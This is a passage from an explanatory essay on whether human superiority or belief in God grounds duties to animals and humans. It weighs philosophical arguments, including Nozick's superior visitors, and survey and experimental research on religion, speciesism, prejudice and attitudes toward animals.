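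An act is not a duty just because only humans can do it. Only humans can run casinos, for example, and they have no duty to do so. And if sperm whales, which the essay says have occasionally cared for disabled dolphins, began doing so every day, people would have no less reason to spare pigs. People have a duty to spare a pig because its suffering is a reason not to cause it and because they, unlike cats, can understand this reason. The argument therefore works only if the pig's suffering already matters.

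Wesley J. Smith supports animal welfare but opposes animal rights. He accepts that people may use animals for human benefit if they treat them humanely. In First Things, he denies that human superiority justifies cruelty, and asks what could require us to treat animals properly if being human does not. Being human may explain who has this duty, but it doesn't explain why a pig's treatment matters. Smith would also have to say how much human benefit is enough to justify harming an animal. Requiring humane treatment protects chickens very little if it permits 50 hours of disabling pain for ten slightly better dinners. If it forbids that, Smith's position implies that most chicken farming is wrong, even though he denies that chickens have rights.

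### Beings superior to us

If higher worth always justified using beings of lower worth, humans would be safe only as long as no being ranked above them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the blogger marieljohn (2010) summarises a passage in which Nozick considers this problem. He distinguishes beings that may not be sacrificed for anyone, beings that may be sacrificed only for higher beings, and beings that may be sacrificed even for their equals. People who put animals in the last group usually assume that humans belong in the first, but humans may belong in the second, which would allow sacrificing them for higher beings but not for one another.

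Nozick imagines visitors who claim to be many stages beyond us in moral development. They say we are too primitive to understand these stages, but that a mature moral mind can see that they may sacrifice us. Most people would reject this claim even if they believed that the visitors were wiser and had richer lives. They should then also reject the principle that superior beings may use inferior ones.

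The principle could still apply to animals if it included a threshold, perhaps that no being able to reason and make moral choices may be used, however far others surpass it. This would protect most human adults from the visitors, though overlap between species would remain a problem. It would also change the argument. Pigs could then be used because they lack those abilities, and how far human worth exceeds theirs would no longer matter.

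Kagan accepts that superior beings would count for more than we do, which he finds humbling but not unacceptable. Sebo reports that this is because such beings would still have strong duties to us. People who find that reassuring should accept, for the same reason, that we have strong duties to animals.

Nozick later suggested that members of any species may give extra weight to their own kind (Milburn, 2017, *Robert Nozick on Nonhuman Animals*). Like Bernard Williams's loyalty to humanity, this needs no claim of superiority, and it would let the visitors favour their own kind too. But favouring one's own kind is very different from treating others as livestock. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter's education, but he may not steal another child's savings to pay for it.

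A believer can avoid the problem by saying that God allowed people to eat animals but has given no such permission to visitors. The argument then depends on scripture rather than human superiority.

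## What surveys and experiments show about belief, morality and animals

Surveys and experiments can test claims about what people think and how they behave, such as whether churchgoers care less about pigs than atheists do, or whether countries that lose their religion protect human rights less well. But they can't show what grounds morality. Even if atheists turned out to be kinder than believers, the duty to be kind could still come from God.

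### Who thinks morality needs belief in God?

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries to choose between two statements: that people must believe in God to be moral and have good values, or that they need not. Pew surveyed 28,333 people outside the United States and 3,605 Americans. Evans (2026) reported the results in *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it's necessary*. The table gives some of them alongside the share of people who believe in God, taken from earlier Pew surveys.

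| Country | Say belief in God is necessary for being moral | Believe in God |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 99% | 100% |
| Kenya | 94% | 100% |
| India | 85% | 97% |
| Mexico | 53% | 94% |
| South Korea | 47% | 47% |
| United States | 31% | 78% |
| Germany | 21% | 56% |
| Poland | 16% | 83% |
| Sweden | 10% | 33% |

People are generally more likely to call belief in God necessary for morality in countries with more believers. Poland is an exception, since at most about a fifth of Polish believers call it necessary. South Korea departs from the pattern in the other direction. As many people there call belief necessary as believe in God, so some non-believers must hold this view unless nearly every believer does.

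In the United States, the share who call belief necessary fell from 42% to 31% between online surveys in 2014 and 2025. In Germany it fell from 37% to 21% in three years, but it had stayed between 33% and 39% in five surveys from 2002 to 2022, so such a sudden drop should be treated with caution until another survey confirms it. France's fall from 21% to 16% over the same three years returned it to about its 2019 level. Poland's share fell from 29% to 16%, but Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026), which gives the full results, warns that interviewers there had switched from visiting people to telephoning them. In India, by contrast, the share rose from 70% in the winter of 2013-14 to 85%.

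Pew's question is about whether morality requires belief in God, not whether it requires God to exist. William Lane Craig thinks there would be no moral duties without God, but he also thinks atheists can live good lives, so he could answer, like most Swedes, that belief isn't necessary. An atheist who thinks that only fear of hell keeps most people honest could answer, like most Indonesians, that it is. The figures therefore don't show how many people accept the argument from duty.

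The evidence on whether believers behave better is mixed. In *Does religious priming induce greater prejudice*, Snell and colleagues (2022) cite two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. One found that reminders of religion are associated with more helpful behaviour, perhaps because they make believers feel that God is watching. The other found that more religious people tend to be more racist. Both findings could be true, since a reminder may briefly improve someone's behaviour without making them less prejudiced than other people.

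### Are religious people less concerned about animals?

*Egalitarian and Continuity-Based Views* (Rabinovitch and Parzuchowski, 2025) compared religious and non-religious people from the Judeo-Christian tradition in three studies. In the first, with 253 participants, each group thought its own members were more typical of people who help animals. The other two studies asked about participants' own views. In one, with 133 people, atheists and agnostics were more supportive of protecting migrating amphibians. In the other, with 461 people, those with atheistic beliefs were more supportive of rescuing animals during a flood and more willing to donate money for it. These differences remained after controlling for politics.

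In the amphibian study, non-believers were less attached to a hierarchy with humans at the top, and in the flood study they saw humans and animals as more alike. These attitudes statistically account for at least part of the difference, but that doesn't show that losing one's faith produces them, since someone might leave a church because she already thinks humans and animals are alike.

Uri Lifshin, Jeff Greenberg and Daniel Sullivan surveyed American undergraduates for *Religiosity and Support for Killing Animals* (2018). Moderately religious students gave the least support to killing animals, while very religious and non-religious students gave the most. Belief in God by itself was associated with less support. The researchers found the same U-shaped pattern in data from four earlier experiments. According to Dolan (2018), who interviewed Lifshin for *Those high and low in religiosity*,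 the survey covered 1,078 students, mainly Christian, and the researchers took account of their gender and politics.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to because the studies asked very different questions. Lifshin's team asked students whether they agreed with statements such as "An experiment should never cause the killing of animals". An atheist who would pay to rescue animals from a flood might disagree with that statement because she supports cancer research. The word "never" also means that people who would allow a few exceptions give the same answer as people who don't care about animals at all.

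A U-shaped pattern can also make it misleading to compare all believers with all non-believers, because the result depends on how religious the believers in the sample are. Suppose, as an invented example, that support for killing animals averages 5 out of 10 among non-religious people, 3 among the moderately religious and 6 among the very religious. If four-fifths of the believers in a sample are moderately religious, believers average 3.6 and appear less supportive than non-believers. If four-fifths are very religious, believers average 5.4 and appear more supportive.

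In most of the larger surveys, religious people show less concern for animals. Park and Valentino (2019) report in *Animals Are People Too* that more religiously active Americans are less likely to support animal rights. They used surveys of roughly 1,500 Americans from 1993, 1994 and 2008, as they explain in Good Authority's *Who supports animal rights?*. In *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, Jaeger (2024) used a 2008 survey of 46 European countries to study who agreed that "humans were meant to rule over nature". After allowing for differences such as age, education and politics, he found that religious people had about 21% higher odds of agreeing more strongly. But a Christian might agree because Genesis says so and still think, as Pope Francis does, that ruling over nature means taking care of it.

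In Jaeger's second study, of 1,566 Dutch people, members of a religion rated meat from conventional chicken and pig farms 0.42 points more favourably on a seven-point scale than other people did. But they did not report eating meat significantly more often or in significantly larger amounts.

Some studies also find that attitudes toward animals differ by religious affiliation. *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern for Farm Animal Welfare*, a review of research in developed countries, cites a study in which Catholics and people with no religion found animal research less acceptable than traditional Protestants did. In another study it cites, members of liberal Christian denominations generally had more humane attitudes than members of conservative ones. *Do religious beliefs influence concerns for animal welfare?*, a study of Muslim school staff, notes that some earlier research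 found no significant difference by affiliation.

In *Atheism in the American Animal Rights Movement*, 210 of 287 American vegans surveyed in 2017 (73%) were atheists or agnostics. This doesn't show that most atheists care about animals, since vegans may be only a small share of atheists.

Politics is an obvious alternative explanation for many of these findings. In *Farm Animal Welfare on the Mind and Meat in the Diet*, a study of more than 2,000 Dutch households, Hajer, Borghuis and colleagues (2026) found that, of the background factors they examined, political orientation was most strongly associated with both concern for farm animals and how often people ate meat. If conservatives are more religious and also less worried about farm animals, religion and low concern will go together even if neither causes the other. Researchers can control for politics, as several of these teams did,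 but they may miss some other difference, such as growing up on a farm. Lifshin points out that a controlled experiment can hardly settle the matter, because it is very hard to make people more or less religious.

Other experiments concern the reputation of atheists, whom many people suspect of immorality. *The Limits of Antiatheist Prejudice* tested whether this suspicion extends to harming animals. The test used the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. For example, someone who reads about a man who torments animals may think he is more likely to be a teacher who believes in God than to be a teacher. That is impossible, since every believing teacher is a teacher, but the mistake suggests that cruelty fits the reader's idea of a believer.

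In two studies, with 288 and 306 participants, people linked harming animals most often with criminals, then with believers, and least often with non-believers. In a third, 248 participants chose whom to hire for a job that involved harming animals. They picked a believer over an atheist because they expected the believer to have a more hierarchical view of humans and animals. The usual suspicion of atheists therefore has limits, but these studies don't show that believers are crueller, since people can be as wrong about believers as they often are about atheists.

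### Does respect for human rights decline with religion?

In a 2008 lecture, Wolterstorff predicted that if the religious basis of human worth erodes, respect for rights will eventually erode too, and "we will slide back into tribalism". He qualified this a year later, writing that he was "not a prophet" and that his worry concerned the long run and the protection of people with severe impairments. He also doubted that modern societies were losing their religion. But some have already lost much of it. Only a third of Swedes believe in God, for instance, so researchers can look for early signs of the erosion he feared.

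Comparisons between countries show the opposite of what a simple version of his prediction implies. *Is religion the enemy of human rights?* (2019) reports that governments have worse records on most human rights where citizens are more religious. In *Does Religiosity Promote Property Rights and the Rule of Law?*, Berggren and Bjørnskov (2012) compared up to 112 countries and found that property rights and the rule of law tended to be weaker where a larger share of people said religion was important in their daily lives.

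These results do not show that religion harms rights. *Rising Security and Religious Decline* sets out the theory that people become more religious when they feel less secure. If so, a peaceful and prosperous country may have both fair courts and low church attendance without either causing the other. Rights violations could also make people more religious, because a government that jails its critics makes life less secure.

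Wolterstorff's prediction is also about how a society changes over time, so comparing Sweden with Nigeria in a single year can't settle whether he is right. He could say that secular Swedes still live by moral habits they inherited from Christianity. That may be true, but unless he says roughly how long such habits last, good behaviour by Swedes can never be evidence against his prediction. A fair test would follow the same countries for decades and examine how they treat people with severe cognitive impairments as belief declines. General measures of property rights or the rule of law may not reflect how these people are treated at all.

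One experiment gives some support to Wolterstorff's idea that thinking about God restrains people. *Thinking About God Discourages Dehumanization of Religious Outgroups* (Smith, Pasek and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with American Christians and Israeli Jews. In the last, 774 Christians rated how human Christians, Muslims and atheists seemed, on a 101-point scale from a chimpanzee silhouette to a human one. They then wrote about how God would want them to view people of different religions, and rated the groups again.

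On average, they rated the groups 3.3 points less animal-like the second time, and the gap between their own group and the others narrowed. The change is small, and some of it may have come from rating the groups twice, because nobody in this study wrote about a different subject. It still suggests that a believer who stops thinking about God may lose one reason for seeing outsiders as fully human. The researchers warn that their work does not show that believers dehumanise others less than non-believers do.

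Religion may affect politics through social life as well as belief. *Religion and support for democracy* finds that private belief goes with traditional values, which reduce support for democracy, while taking part in a religious community increases political interest and trust in institutions, which usually raise that support. If so, declining churchgoing could weaken democracy in some places. The cause would be a loss of civic habits, whereas Wolterstorff fears the loss of a reason to think that every human being has great worth.

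Secular governments can also threaten rights. Saiya and Manchanda argue that many European states use secular principles to justify restricting minority religions while favouring the majority's, and that this makes violence against minorities more likely. Communist governments that suppressed religion did far worse. Both examples concern what states did to believers, whereas Wolterstorff asks what happens when people gradually stop believing of their own accord.

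### Does raising animals endanger people?

Most research suggests that people who reject human superiority care more about disadvantaged groups than people who accept it. One might expect the opposite if, as some worry, lowering the barrier between humans and animals leaves vulnerable people less protected. Wesley J. Smith has a related fear, that people who think of themselves as just another animal will behave like one.

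Lucius Caviola and his colleagues developed a Speciesism Scale in *The moral standing of animals* (2019). It measures how far people agree with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". In five studies, they found that scores were stable over four weeks and predicted food choices and donations to help animals. High scorers also tended to be more racist, sexist and homophobic.

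Jaeger found a similar pattern among 56,759 Europeans. People who would not want a neighbour of another race had 28% higher odds of agreeing more strongly that humans were meant to rule over nature, or 22% after he allowed for differences such as age, religion and politics. If 40% of other people agreed, 28% higher odds would mean that about 46% of the racially prejudiced group did. The difference is modest, and it rests on a single question about nature that does not mention animals.

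In Jaeger's Dutch study, people who were more prejudiced against immigrants tended to view meat from conventional farms more favourably, but the correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people. They were also more likely to think such meat morally acceptable, but this link was weaker and was no longer statistically significant once Jaeger controlled for other differences.

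Park and Valentino found that Americans who support animal rights are more likely to support the rights of racial minorities, gay people, undocumented immigrants and the poor. States that protect these groups better also tend to have stronger animal protection laws. In *Animal Respect and the Light Triad*, Kaliský, Kaliská and Kazáňová (2026) surveyed 294 Slovak adults and found that respect for animals correlated at 0.45 with valuing the dignity and worth of other people. They recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, so the figure may not hold for Slovaks in general. Still, it gives no sign that people respect animals at the expense of humans.

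Fewer studies deal with disabled people, who are central to the worry. Krings, Dhont and Salmen (2021), in *The Moral Divide Between High- and Low-Status Animals*, describe a study by the psychologist Lynne Jackson of two groups of university students, in which those who scored higher on speciesism had more negative attitudes towards disabled people and other low-status groups, but not towards high-status groups such as bankers. In their own survey of 196 British adults, Krings and her colleagues found that people who believed more strongly in human supremacy felt less moral concern for every kind of animal they were asked about. The correlation was -0.48 for animals that people eat and -0.40 for companion animals such as dogs.

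Psychologists often explain these links by social dominance orientation, a preference for a society in which some groups dominate others. Someone who likes hierarchies may look down on both immigrants and pigs. In some studies the link between speciesism and ethnic prejudice disappears once researchers control for this preference, though Jackson found that part of it remained. If this preference causes both attitudes, persuading people to respect pigs might not reduce their prejudice against immigrants.

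It would also be unfair to infer that human exceptionalists are bigots. Matthew Scully, who argues that human power over animals creates a duty of mercy, could agree that animals count for less than humans. Someone who beats his dog could agree too, and both would get the same score on that question of the scale. Even if most people who believe in human superiority were prejudiced, the belief could still be true.

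These findings should reassure people who fear that ordinary sympathy for animals drives out sympathy for humans. They are less relevant to Peter Singer's philosophy. Someone who wants to protect chimpanzees as strictly as people, as Tom Regan did, will score low on speciesism, but so will someone who accepts Singer's view that killing a newborn wrongs it less than killing an adult wrongs the adult. Low scorers today may mostly hold the first view. If so, their good will towards disabled people is little evidence of what would happen if many people adopted Singer's view.

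Whether animals are compared to humans or humans to animals may also matter. Jaeger cites experiments in which people showed more concern for animals after reading or writing about how animals resemble humans. Propagandists who call people cockroaches make the opposite comparison, and rely on their audience believing that cockroaches don't matter. Raising the status of animals could make such insults less dangerous. But the argument from species overlap also compares some humans with animals, and readers may think less of those humans instead of more of the animals. Researchers could test this by asking people who have just read the argument what they would allow doctors to do to someone with profound cognitive impairment, but none of these studies did.
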